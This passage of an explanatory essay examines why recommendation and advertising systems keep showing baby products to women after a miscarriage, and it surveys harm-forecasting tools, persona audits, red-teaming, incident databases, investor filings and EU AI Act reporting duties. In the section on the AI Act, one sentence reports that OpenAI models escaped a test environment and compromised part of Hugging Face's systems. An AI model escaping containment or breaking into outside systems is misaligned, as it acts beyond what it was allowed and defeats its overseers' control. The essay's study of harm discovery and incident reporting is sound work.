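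Some of the impact statements that Boyarskaya and colleagues read show how a failure of imagination can happen. One group of researchers wrote that the effect of their work depended on its users' motivation. This leaves out harms that occur when everyone means well, as the pram maker, the platform and Anna all did. Other statements set harms against unrelated benefits, as Facebook's product manager did when he said of Meyer's case that Year in Review had been awesome for many people. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend asking who might be affected, including people who do not use the system, and involving them in the design. For a pregnancy feature, involving a midwife or someone who had miscarried would probably have been enough to anticipate the harm.

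Economists and legal scholars offer another explanation, which applies even when the people writing the rules have good imaginations. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, partly because people overlook things, but also because writing out every case costs too much and some terms would be impossible to enforce. Contracts still work because laws and customs supply the missing terms. For example, a shop assistant who earns a commission on every pram will not try to sell one to a customer who has just said that her baby died. The assistant's contract does not forbid it, but the assistant knows how people behave towards the bereaved and that the owner would be appalled.

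AI researchers have applied this idea to the goals that designers give software. A ranking system's score plays the role of the commission and rewards clicks, shares and long pauses. But the system doesn't have the assistant's upbringing, so nothing makes up for what the designers leave out of the score.

Writing down rules for common situations would take less work than it might seem. A platform that checked 30 life events against 200 types of product at five points in time, such as the week after a death and its first anniversary, would have 30,000 combinations to check. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, or a little more than a year's work for one person. A company the size of Meta could easily afford that, and prams after a miscarriage would be among the first combinations it checked. The list would still miss the honey advertisement that might upset Dana, who associates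 her grandfather with honeybees.

"Do not show prams to a woman who has miscarried" is a clear rule, but enforcing it is harder because the platform must know about the miscarriage. In *Pregnancy Loss and Unethical Algorithms*, Golpayegani suggests that advertising systems could recognise a loss and then recommend care for the woman's mental or physical health. Google's policy, however, bars advertisers from targeting people based on this kind of hardship. Both positions are reasonable, and a rule-writer would have to choose between them.

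Language models have weakened the claim that software lacks shared norms. A current model can identify a pram advertisement as inappropriate for a woman who has just written about her miscarriage, if someone gives it her message and asks. A company could use such a model to check advertisements before they appear, but it would have to give the model access to a good deal of private material. The check would also miss women who had told nobody about their miscarriage.

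### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Golpayegani would probably find both explanations too generous. Pregnancy loss is common, and Golpayegani rejects the claim that systems cannot recognise it, given how much they already infer about people. If a platform detected a million pregnancies a year and 10% later ended in a loss, as in the earlier example, it would have 100,000 chances a year to make this mistake. The platform could be nearly certain that these losses would happen, even though it would not know which women would have them. On this view, the companies lacked a reason to act or did not pay attention.

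This is convincing for pregnancy loss and less so for some of the other cases. The photograph of a man's wife with the friend she later left him for was much harder to anticipate. Harms also look more obvious once someone has described them. Boyarskaya and colleagues ask who can foresee a harm, and the answer may vary within one company. A support worker who reads complaints about baby advertisements may know of harms that the engineer adjusting the ranking score has never heard about.

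*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported AI failures by cause. It distinguishes "missing safety features", which it classes as an engineering failure, from "unanticipated interactions", which arise after release. The prams recommended to Anna could go under either heading, depending on whether one thinks the engineers should have planned for miscarriage or could not have foreseen it.

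The incentive to ignore the problem may also be weaker than critics assume. In the earlier invented auction, one woman in five has had a loss after two silent weeks. At that point the pram advertisement is worth about 5.3 cents to the platform, and the hardware shop's is worth 2 cents. If the platform shows all five women the hardware advertisement, it gives up about 17 cents to spare one woman one pram advertisement. At that rate, sparing 100,000 women a hundred pram advertisements each would cost about $1.7 million a year. This ignores the downside for pram makers and for pregnant women who wanted to see prams, and real prices could be very different. But if the true figure were anywhere near this, it would be small next to Meta's revenue. Inattention would then be a better explanation than greed, because a company that doesn't measure the distress has no reason to ask what preventing it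 would cost.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of why the rules missed these harms. If miscarriage never came up in a company's pre-release risk reviews, that would suggest a failure of imagination. If it came up and a manager rejected a fix because of lost sales, that would point to incentives. If somebody raised it and nobody followed up, that would point to inattention. Without such documents, outsiders can look at what companies did once they knew about a harm. A company that had not thought of a harm should act fairly quickly after someone describes it, at least when the fix is easy.

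By that test, Facebook did reasonably well with Year in Review, since Meyer found the next year's version much more careful. The record in advertising is worse. Brockell published her letter in 2018, and in 2025 Dr Newton was still describing women who saw adverts for prams after a miscarriage. Incentives could explain the difference, because Year in Review was not an advertisement and changing it probably cost little revenue. The difficulty of the task could also explain it, because leaving a picture blank is much easier than detecting a miscarriage.

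A fairer comparison would use an advertising remedy that needs no detection, such as a button on every pram advertisement that stops all baby advertisements for a year. If a company knew about the problem and could build the button cheaply but declined to, difficulty would be a poor excuse. Facebook's setting for parenting advertisements, which its head of advertising pointed out to Brockell, was a partial version of this button. Facebook had built it before her letter appeared, so somebody there had already imagined users who would not want those advertisements.

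## Looking for harms before release

A company that wants to foresee such harms can search for them deliberately before it releases a feature. There are three main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What testers do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario exercise | A description of the product | Imagine who might use it and whom it could hurt | A list of possible harms |
| Persona audit | Artificial accounts with invented histories | Run the accounts and record what the system shows them | A measure of how often something appears |
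| Red-teaming | A working system and instructions | Try to make the system cause harm | Examples of failures |

Outside researchers can usually run persona audits only on products already in use, so the published examples below are audits of released products. A company could run the same tests on an unreleased version.

### Prompting people to imagine harms

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built at Google for people who create applications by writing instructions for a language model. While designing it, they interviewed six such people who had no expertise in responsible AI, and none usually thought about harms while writing those instructions.

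Farsight compares the user's instructions with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays a warning if many of them are similar. The user can then open a branching diagram in which a language model suggests uses for the application, then people each use might affect, then harms to those people. The user can edit, delete or add to any of these. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram but keeps the warning and a sidebar of news reports, suggested uses and harms.

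To test Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a toxic-text detector with one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of 20 harm categories. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the first and last lists shows what participants had learned.

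On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms the second time, the 14 who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. People with experience in responsible AI rated the likelihood and severity of the harms, and the average ratings did not change significantly in any group.

At first, most people started their search for harms from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from a particular person using the software in a particular situation. Farsight's users also thought more about knock-on harms and harms that occur when the software works as intended. The last kind is the one to look for in a case like Anna's, since nothing in the pram auction malfunctioned.

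The second list came straight after the exercise, so the study does not show whether the habit lasts. The study also took place outside ordinary work, where people have less time. One engineer in the design interviews admitted to using compliance tools only when required.

### Whether a longer list is a better one

Three more harms are useful only if some of them are worth acting on, and the ratings are too unreliable to show whether they are. Seven people rated 989 harms, with three people rating each one. Their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could have missed a modest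 rise or fall in the quality of the suggested harms.

A list of risks can also grow by repeating familiar ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It found 64,116 descriptions with a section on risks, but 96% of these sections were exact duplicates. About 44% of the risks mentioned concerned discrimination or toxic content, and 37% concerned technical failures. Only 4% concerned malicious use such as fraud, compared with 17% of the risks listed by academic researchers and 22% of the cases in the AI Incident Database.

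The database is an imperfect standard because it consists of cases that reached the news. A deepfake fraud is more likely to make the news than a woman quietly closing an app after seeing a cot. Rao and colleagues point out that slow and diffuse harms are also less likely to be reported. Their comparison shows that developers and journalists notice different things, and both may overlook a case like Anna's.

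Several tools use past cases to try to improve people's lists of possible harms. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks recorded incidents by how closely they match a new product's technology, operation and users. It also describes BLIP, a system that collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Tools like these could have shown Brockell's story to a team designing baby advertisements in 2019. They are well suited to harms that somebody has described but no rule covers, but a team still depends on its own ideas or a language model's suggestions for harms that nobody has recorded.

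### A week on TikTok with artificial accounts

A persona audit measures what a system does, so it depends less on people's guesses. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) used one to test whether TikTok distinguishes people seeking help with their mental health from people expressing distress. Half of the audit's 30 new accounts began with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half with searches such as "depression help".

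During the first week of January 2026, software guided by a language model scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day on each account. On some accounts, it watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds. On others, it moved on from those videos and lingered on everything else, and on the rest it watched every video for about seven seconds. Combining two kinds of search with these three kinds of behaviour produced six conditions, with five accounts in each. The accounts received 8,727 videos in total.

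Viewing behaviour affected the recommendations much more than the original search did. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11% to 13% for accounts that avoided them, and 16% to 20% for accounts that treated all videos the same. These proportions were similar whether the original search asked for help or expressed distress, and Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treated the two kinds of search as broadly equivalent.

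That is less true of the videos' content than of their quantity. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help were shown more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress were shown more potentially harmful ones. But the accounts that had asked for help were still shown some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

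The audit was small, and the software that labelled the videos was only moderately accurate at recognising harmful ones. Jamie and colleagues interpret the 11% to 13% on the avoiding accounts as a lasting effect of the first day's searches. This is plausible, but all 30 accounts had made such searches, so there is no way to know how much mental-health content TikTok would have shown them without them.

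Jamie and colleagues looked for a known harm. They chose searches about depression and labelled videos under headings such as self-harm, misinformation and self-diagnosis. This let them measure a danger that TikTok's users could not easily have measured themselves. But if one of the accounts had belonged to a recently bereaved father, the software would probably have labelled a cheerful video of a girl's sixth birthday as harmless.

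Audit results may also go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce earlier TikTok audits and found that this took extensive effort and changes to the methods. The findings often held only briefly, partly because the platform and its content had changed. A company that tests a feature before release would therefore need to keep testing it afterwards.

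### Red-teaming without a history

Red-teaming can look for unknown harms because testers can in principle try anything, but in practice their instructions narrow the search. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, mostly for testing generative AI. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single subject, such as medicine. The paper concludes that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers often work from broad, ready-made lists that have little to do with what users expect or the setting in which they use the system.

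Even a tester with open instructions would have trouble finding Anna's problem. On a new account, the network has no searches, clicks or pauses to use, so it shows popular posts and general advertisements. There would be nothing wrong with a pram appearing among them. The harm occurs only after the system has detected a pregnancy, the pregnancy has been lost, and the advertisements have continued for weeks. Testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

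The delay also limits how many attempts a tester gets. A tester trying to make a chatbot produce a slur can send a hundred different messages in an afternoon and learn from each, while a tester looking for Anna's problem gets one attempt every few months.

A company has quicker options than an outsider. It could insert an invented user history into a test copy of its software and move the clock forward. This would show how the ranking model responds to a long silence, though the test copy would need realistic bids from advertisers to reproduce the auction. Employees could also test with their own accounts, which may have years of history. But few of them will be going through the relevant life event, and it would be unkind to ask those who are to take part.

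### A test for pregnancy loss

Jo and colleagues came close to testing for this harm when they logged pregnancy losses in fertility apps, but they did not track the advertisements a user might see in the following weeks. A fuller test could include that step.

The testers create three groups of ten accounts. The first represents women whose pregnancies continue, the second women who miscarry in the twelfth week, and the third women who are not pregnant. From the fourth week of pregnancy to the twelfth, the first two groups behave identically, searching for early symptoms, following pregnancy accounts, watching nursery videos and clicking on a few prams. All three groups share some ordinary interests, such as cookery. Before going further, the testers check that the first two groups are seeing more baby products than the third. If they are not, the system has not detected the pregnancy and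 there is nothing to test yet.

In the twelfth week, the second group searches for information about miscarriage and stops clicking on baby products. It should still visit pregnancy websites, because Golpayegani notes that women continue to rely on them after a loss. A second round could use a weaker signal, such as silence, or a stronger one, such as hiding every baby advertisement. The accounts should not announce a loss in a support group, where real people would spend time comforting someone who does not exist.

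The testers then record everything the accounts see for 32 weeks, until about a month after the due date. Stopping after a fortnight would miss the cot in August and the nappies in October. For each item they note the subject, the stage of pregnancy it implies and what it shows, since a photograph of a glowing pregnant woman may hurt more than a packet of vitamins. They can then calculate how much of the pregnancy-related content remains:

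share remaining = (L − N) / (P − N)

L is the percentage of items shown to the group with a loss that are baby-related. P is the same percentage for the group whose pregnancies continue, and N is the percentage for the group that was never pregnant. Suppose that eight weeks after the loss, L is 8%, P is 12% and N is 2%. The share of the pregnancy-related increase that remains is (L − N) / (P − N) = (8 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 60%. A result near zero would mean that the system had stopped treating the women who had a loss as pregnant.

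The last step is to show the recorded feeds to people who have had a miscarriage and are willing to look at them. The formula counts baby products, which is only a proxy for distress. These reviewers might pass over the vitamins and point to an old post in which a friend congratulated the woman on her news. This step is the most likely to uncover a harm the testers had not thought of.

### Four thousand scenarios

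Pregnancy loss is one life event among many. As an illustration, suppose that a company lists 20 life events and divides each into five phases, from first suspicion to the first anniversary. It considers four relationships: the event may happen to the user, a partner, a relative or a friend. It also has ten product surfaces, meaning places where it shows recommendations, such as the main feed, memories, friend suggestions and emails. The number of scenarios is:

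20 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 4,000

One scenario to test would be the memories shown to a man in the weeks after his partner's miscarriage. Testing all 4,000 scenarios separately, with 30 accounts for each, would take 120,000 accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent audits, used 1,120.

A single account can pass through all five phases and visit all ten surfaces, so the task requires only 20 × 4 = 80 different histories and 2,400 accounts, a little over twice as many accounts as in that audit. Reaching the first anniversary would take more than a year in real time, but a large company could run a test that long.

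Interpreting the results would be harder. If a system treats every group alike and testers flag any difference that chance would produce only one time in 20, they will get about 200 false alarms from 4,000 comparisons. Morosini and colleagues changed an account's apparent age, gender or location and found about twice as many significant effects on particular personas as chance would produce, so perhaps half of those effects were flukes. Testers would need to repeat the suspicious cases with new accounts.

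The list of scenarios also leaves out combinations of life events, such as a miscarriage and a separation in the same month. Including every pair of different life events, each in any phase and relationship, would give 760,000 scenarios. Morosini and colleagues consider it infeasible to search every possible user history, because each recommendation changes what the user does next.

Better test design can reduce the number of accounts needed for some questions. To learn which of 20 emails triggers an advertisement, a tester might in theory need an account for every combination of emails, which is more than a million. *XRay* needs far fewer because it assumes that only one email or a small combination is responsible, so the number of accounts grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. This assumption suits advertisements with a clear trigger, but *XRay* says its system would need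 significant changes to detect targeting based on a broad interest learned over time, which is closer to how a network might infer Anna's pregnancy.

### Language models as testers

Language models make it cheaper to run many varied accounts. Morosini and colleagues gave GPT-4o 14 personas based on American census data and political surveys, and let it browse X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had little effect on average, but the effects differed between personas. A company that looked only at averages could therefore miss a harm to a small group.

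These are new findings about harms that researchers already knew about. Morosini and colleagues chose toxicity, polarisation and political slant as outcomes because earlier audits had measured them. Other researchers simulate the platform as well as the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users personas and memories to measure whether recommendations become less varied, which is also a familiar concern. In the TikTok audit, too, the language models found new instances within categories that people had chosen.

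Simulated users might find new categories of harm if researchers used them differently. A tester could ask a model playing a bereaved father to explain what in his feed would hurt, without giving it a list of harms. The answers would need careful checking. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that it is difficult to tell why a simulated user made a choice, or whether the choice fits the person it is meant to represent. The agents on X also judged each post using a fixed persona, so they could not simulate a user who grows tired of a subject or is more upset by the tenth post showing a pram than by the first.

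A model's suggestions also depend on what people have written. A model asked about baby advertisements would probably suggest miscarriage as a harm, because the problem is well documented. Farsight's suggestions often surprised its users, so a model can alert a design team to harms that are new to them. This is valuable because people outside the team already know about many harms. The users' surprise is weaker evidence that a model could discover a harm nobody has described.

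### Cha's objections to audits

Some researchers think that even better tests of this kind would still be inadequate. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that many auditors mistakenly assume that they can specify harms outside real use, that members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time. The argument covers harms that users can recognise and report as upsetting, but not slurs and other content that almost everyone agrees is harmful.

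The first objection is partly right. Golpayegani could describe the problem with pram advertisements without watching anyone use a phone, and a tester can turn that description into an experiment. But only Dana could have explained why the honey advertisement might upset her. An audit is still useful if auditors can specify only some harms in advance, provided that nobody takes a good result as proof that the system is harmless.

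The evidence for the second objection is stronger. In the interviews about Facebook's memories, some bereaved people treasured a photograph of a dead relative, while others were upset to see one while at work. An audit that counted all such photographs as harms to "the bereaved", or none of them, would be wrong about many. Testers can reduce this problem by consulting several people from each group and recording where they disagree, but they cannot consult everyone.

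Anna's case supports the third objection, since the same pram was welcome in April and painful in June. Testers could deal with this change by running accounts for longer, as in the pregnancy-loss test. Cha also means that people's understanding of harm can change. Someone may enjoy recommendations based on her culture for months and later see them as stereotypes. An artificial account with a fixed persona would not reproduce that change.

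Cha applies the argument to generative AI and describes older recommender systems as often stable and predictable enough for testers to go through their outputs. This seems to overstate how easy those systems are to test. A platform may have a fixed stock of advertisements, but testers would also have to consider who sees each one and when. The three objections therefore apply to older recommender systems almost as well as to generative AI.

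The system could be personalised further until it learns what upsets each user. Cha replies that people with unusual needs would then have to endure more mistakes, correct them more often and reveal more about themselves. Anna would have to see enough prams for the software to detect her distress, or tell it about the miscarriage.

Cha would instead let people mark the moment when something feels harmful and, if they wish, explain why. They could also adopt or reject descriptions written by others, so that not everyone would have to write their own. Brockell could then have reported more than that an advertisement was irrelevant. Cha has not tested the proposal, and acknowledges that people may not trust a large company with such reports and that the company could ignore the reports.

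## Incident databases and official incident reports

A company can also learn from harms that have happened elsewhere, if somebody has recorded them. The usual model is aviation, where American investigators publish a database of accidents so that the makers and operators of other aircraft can learn from them. An AI incident database does the same for cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The aviation database inspired the AI Incident Database, according to Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*. Entry 170 in the AI Incident Database is the story of Target and the pregnant teenager.

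### The Target story as a database entry

Entry 170 in the AI Incident Database summarizes the case in one sentence, which states that Target "allegedly" predicted the pregnancy and that critics have questioned both the algorithm and the authenticity of the claims. The editors link to Duhigg's article, the Forbes article based on it, and Fraser's 2020 rebuttal.

The editors date the incident to 1 June 2003, although Duhigg gives no date for the father's visit. An editor may have arrived at 2003 by starting from 2002, when Pole joined Target, and adding the year or so between the model and the visit; 1 June looks like a placeholder. The entry came at least eight years after the 2012 press coverage, since the database opened to the public only in 2020.

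Software labeled the entry using a classification of AI risks from MIT. It filed the case under privacy, in a category for "obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information", and marked it "Intentional", which the classification defines as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The prediction fits that definition because Target wanted it, but a father learning about his daughter's pregnancy from a mailer does not. Someone using this label to search the database for unexpected harms would miss the case.

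The labels also omit the doubt that the editors kept by writing "allegedly" in the description. The category is for correct inferences, so a researcher who downloads and counts the labels will count this case like any other. The count of three reports could also mislead, because one disputes the story and the other two depend on the same unnamed employee. Still, linking to the rebuttal and leaving the question open seems fair.

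The AI Incident Database page *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm* lists the harmed parties as "Target customers", "Consumers", "Privacy" and "Biometric data subjects". The list omits the daughter and her father. It includes "Privacy", which is not a person, and "Biometric data subjects", although Pole used shopping records rather than faces or fingerprints.

The entry records the name of the company, the kind of technology, the links and the existence of a dispute. It omits that women reacted badly to Target's test mailings and that Target decided to disguise its baby offers. A designer would probably learn more from those details than from the famous anecdote, but has to open Duhigg's article to find them. The site also suggests three similar incidents, selected by comparing texts, which concern software for predicting reoffending, software for predicting crime and a scheduling system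 at Starbucks. None of them would lead a designer of baby advertisements to Gillian Brockell's letter.

### How the collections find their cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide how to record it. People also select and write up the cases in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The OECD's incidents monitor uses software to collect news from around the world and group articles about the same event.

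In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three collections. Because the OECD monitor also covers hazards that have not hurt anyone, they used language models to check whether each of its news items described an actual harm. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor, which collects news automatically, supplied 6,129 of them, or about two thirds.

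Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that entries in incident databases are typically news events, often about misuse. One entry they looked at described the New Orleans police's use of banned facial-recognition software, rather than a particular mistake by the software. Adding up entries like this gives rough counts of news events by type and severity, but little information about how any one system behaves.

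Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode, along with any resulting lawsuits, as one incident. This makes sense when a faulty car crashes once and the lawsuit lasts three years. But if a newspaper reported that a network was showing prams to women who had miscarried, Anna and everyone else in her position could end up as a single entry.

### What companies told their investors

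Allmendinger and colleagues also asked whether companies had warned of these harms. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. The models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100.

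For 1,901 incidents, filings exist from both before and after the event. The table shows whether at least one company involved in each incident had disclosed that type of risk.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the cases, the companies did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in the next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). Even when a filing had already covered the risk, companies seldom added anything specific afterwards. For example, after the EU fined Meta over personalised advertising, Meta revised the relevant passage only in general terms.

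A filing shows what a company thought its investors needed to know, so the 950 incidents may not all be failures of foresight. Suppose that 100,000 women each won $100 from Meta for a month of pram advertisements. The total of $10 million would be about 0.006% of Meta's 2024 revenue of roughly $164 billion. Meta could foresee this and still have no reason to mention it to investors.

A disclosed risk is also weak evidence of foresight. A company that warns that its AI "may compromise privacy" has disclosed the type of risk in entry 170, but it may not have thought about pregnancy. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general. The proportion of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show that companies became better at anticipating harm. Warnings about many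 risks increased together after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that companies were responding to the same events or copying the same language.

The comparison is more informative about which harms companies leave out. Companies had already disclosed the type of risk in 62% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but in only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. To test whether this could be chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. Shuffling gave 54% and 29%, so companies omitted harms to society far more often than chance would explain. The researchers think companies disclose a harm mainly when it could cost them money. Privacy and discrimination incidents went undisclosed less often than harms to society, at about 55% to 64%, perhaps because their victims can sometimes sue. The study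 has no separate figure for harms from life-event inference, but people upset by an advertisement rarely sue, so companies may have little financial reason to disclose these harms.

### The legal duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, whether or not investors would care. The European Commission says one aim is to detect risks early. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for the most disruptive incidents. The reports go to the authorities and not to the public, so they would not automatically reach the incident databases or other designers.

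In December 2026 this duty is in force but has very little to apply to. *Article 113* set the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their designs change significantly.

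An advertisement or a resurfaced photograph would probably not qualify even after 2027, because the list of sensitive uses includes hiring, credit and policing but not ordinary advertising or social media feeds. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out.

The harm would also have to be serious. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft gives life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function and admission to hospital as examples of serious harm to health. Eric Meyer's distress at seeing his daughter's picture on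 Christmas Eve would not meet that standard. A relapse into anorexia might, if it put someone in hospital, since the draft includes indirect causes. But the company would have to learn of the relapse and connect it to the advertisements, and even the patient might not be sure of the cause.

The clause on fundamental rights is more promising for Anna. If the pram advertisements broke the EU's rules on health data, the breach might count as a serious incident regardless of how upset she was. The company could reply that nothing had gone wrong with the system. According to DLA Piper, the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. The pram auction fits neither description. These questions would matter only if the law treated the advertising system as high-risk.

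For AI inside the largest platforms, the 2026 regulation refers officials first to the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires. A platform can complete one of these assessments without reporting any case in which a person was harmed.

Other reporting duties cover different kinds of event. The GDPR requires companies to report data breaches, which are security failures, but Anna's network used her data as it had planned. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) discuss a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. They warn that future incidents may fall outside the Act's reporting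 duties. If events on that scale might not be covered, a recommender system showing someone prams is unlikely to be reported.

### Why life-event harms rarely become news

Without legal reports, the databases depend largely on journalists. A news story usually needs an event, someone willing to talk about it and an identifiable system. An advertisement for a cot would not usually count as an event, but Brockell's open letter did, and it gave reporters a text to quote. She was a journalist, and Meyer had a blog with a large readership. People without an audience have the same experiences, but reporters are much less likely to hear about them.

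Speaking publicly can also repeat the harm. The lesbian mother who sued Netflix did so as Jane Doe because using her name would have revealed what she was trying to keep private. Someone who has told nobody about a miscarriage would have to disclose it to complain publicly about the advertisements. It can also be hard to identify the system responsible. Target sent its own coupons, but Brockell saw advertisements from several companies and could not tell whose software had chosen which. She addressed her letter to tech companies in general.

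Invented figures can illustrate how this distorts the record. Suppose 100,000 women a year see baby advertisements for weeks after a loss. If one in 200 posts about it publicly and one post in 500 leads to a news story, there will be one story. If delivery robots injure 100 people in the same year and journalists report half of the injuries, 50 injuries will be reported.

baby advertisements: 100,000 × 1/200 × 1/500 = 1 story

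delivery robots: 100 × 1/2 = 50 stories

The robots produced fifty times as many stories as the advertisements, even though the advertisements affected a thousand times as many people. The database would also be a poor way to tell whether a remedy worked. If the platforms prevented 90% of these advertisements, the number of stories would fall from one a year to one a decade, and it would take many years to notice the difference.

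Researchers' selection criteria can narrow the record further. Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, searched six American, British and Australian news outlets for articles from 2024 containing the words "privacy" or "surveillance", and found 257 privacy incidents in 178 articles. Their approach partly suits life-event harms, because they excluded data breaches and looked for systems that hurt people while working as intended. But they also excluded opinion pieces and first-person accounts like Brockell's and Meyer's. A news report about someone being shown prams after a stillbirth might contain neither search word.

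Veitch and colleagues generally required an article to state that somebody had been harmed. They made an exception for targeted advertising, because articles often did not describe the harm it caused. They relied on earlier research to count all such advertising as a harm to people's autonomy. This puts an unwanted shoe advertisement in the same category as a cot advertisement shown to a bereaved mother. They acknowledge that their sample may favour newsworthy events and warn against treating their counts as rates.

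News reports can reveal mechanisms that few people would think of. In one example, people saw advertisements for things that somebody else on the same Wi-Fi network had searched for. A teenager's search for a pregnancy test could therefore affect the advertisements on her father's phone, even if no coupon arrived in the post. One article is enough to alert a designer to this possibility, but not to show how often it happens.

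The AI Incident Database depends on press coverage, but it partly makes up for this by accepting "variants", which are cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing entry. Variants need no outside coverage, so Anna could in principle add her experience to an entry about prams and pregnancy loss. But somebody would first have to get such an entry accepted, and Anna would have to know that the database existed and think of the advertisements she saw as an AI incident.

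### Whether a record stops a harm from happening again

Supporters of incident databases can fairly reply that the databases are meant to prevent known harms from recurring, which does not require a complete count. One good description of Brockell's experience could warn every company that sells baby advertisements. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari argue that AI failures recur largely because developers don't know about earlier ones. In 2015, for example, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates. YouTube recommended violent videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended dangerous "blackout challenge" videos to young users in 2021.

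These examples do not clearly support the explanation. The Google case was famous, so at least some people working on image recognition at Meta had very likely heard of it. The developers may have known about the danger and found it difficult to prevent, or given it a low priority. The same may be true of showing people baby advertisements after a pregnancy loss, a practice that continued long after Brockell's letter.

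To test whether the database raises awareness, the three researchers used it in a university class on AI and society. In an 80-minute session, each student read a page of ten incidents and chose one to analyse. Teams then looked for a case missing from the database and submitted it. Afterwards, students had a better sense of how common and severe AI harms were, and felt more urgency about making systems safe and holding companies accountable. But the study covered only one class at one university, gave its final questionnaire within three days, and did not follow the students into jobs or examine anything they built. The Farsight experiment, which drew on the same database, also measured the harms people listed, not the products they released.

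The evidence that publicity can reduce harm is better in other settings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in financial filings. They also cite an independent audit that led AI companies to narrow the gaps in their systems' error rates. In both cases, outsiders could use the published figures to compare named companies. Entry 170 contains no figure that Target could improve. The researchers found that companies that changed their AI products after an incident were responding to regulators, courts or the press. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement.

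None of this work measures whether an incident database has stopped a harm from recurring. Even a designer who reads the right entry could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, the label on entry 170 presents the Target story as a privacy problem, so a designer might respond by making the inference less obvious, as Target had already done by placing ads for lawn mowers next to ads for nappies.

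## Reports from the people affected

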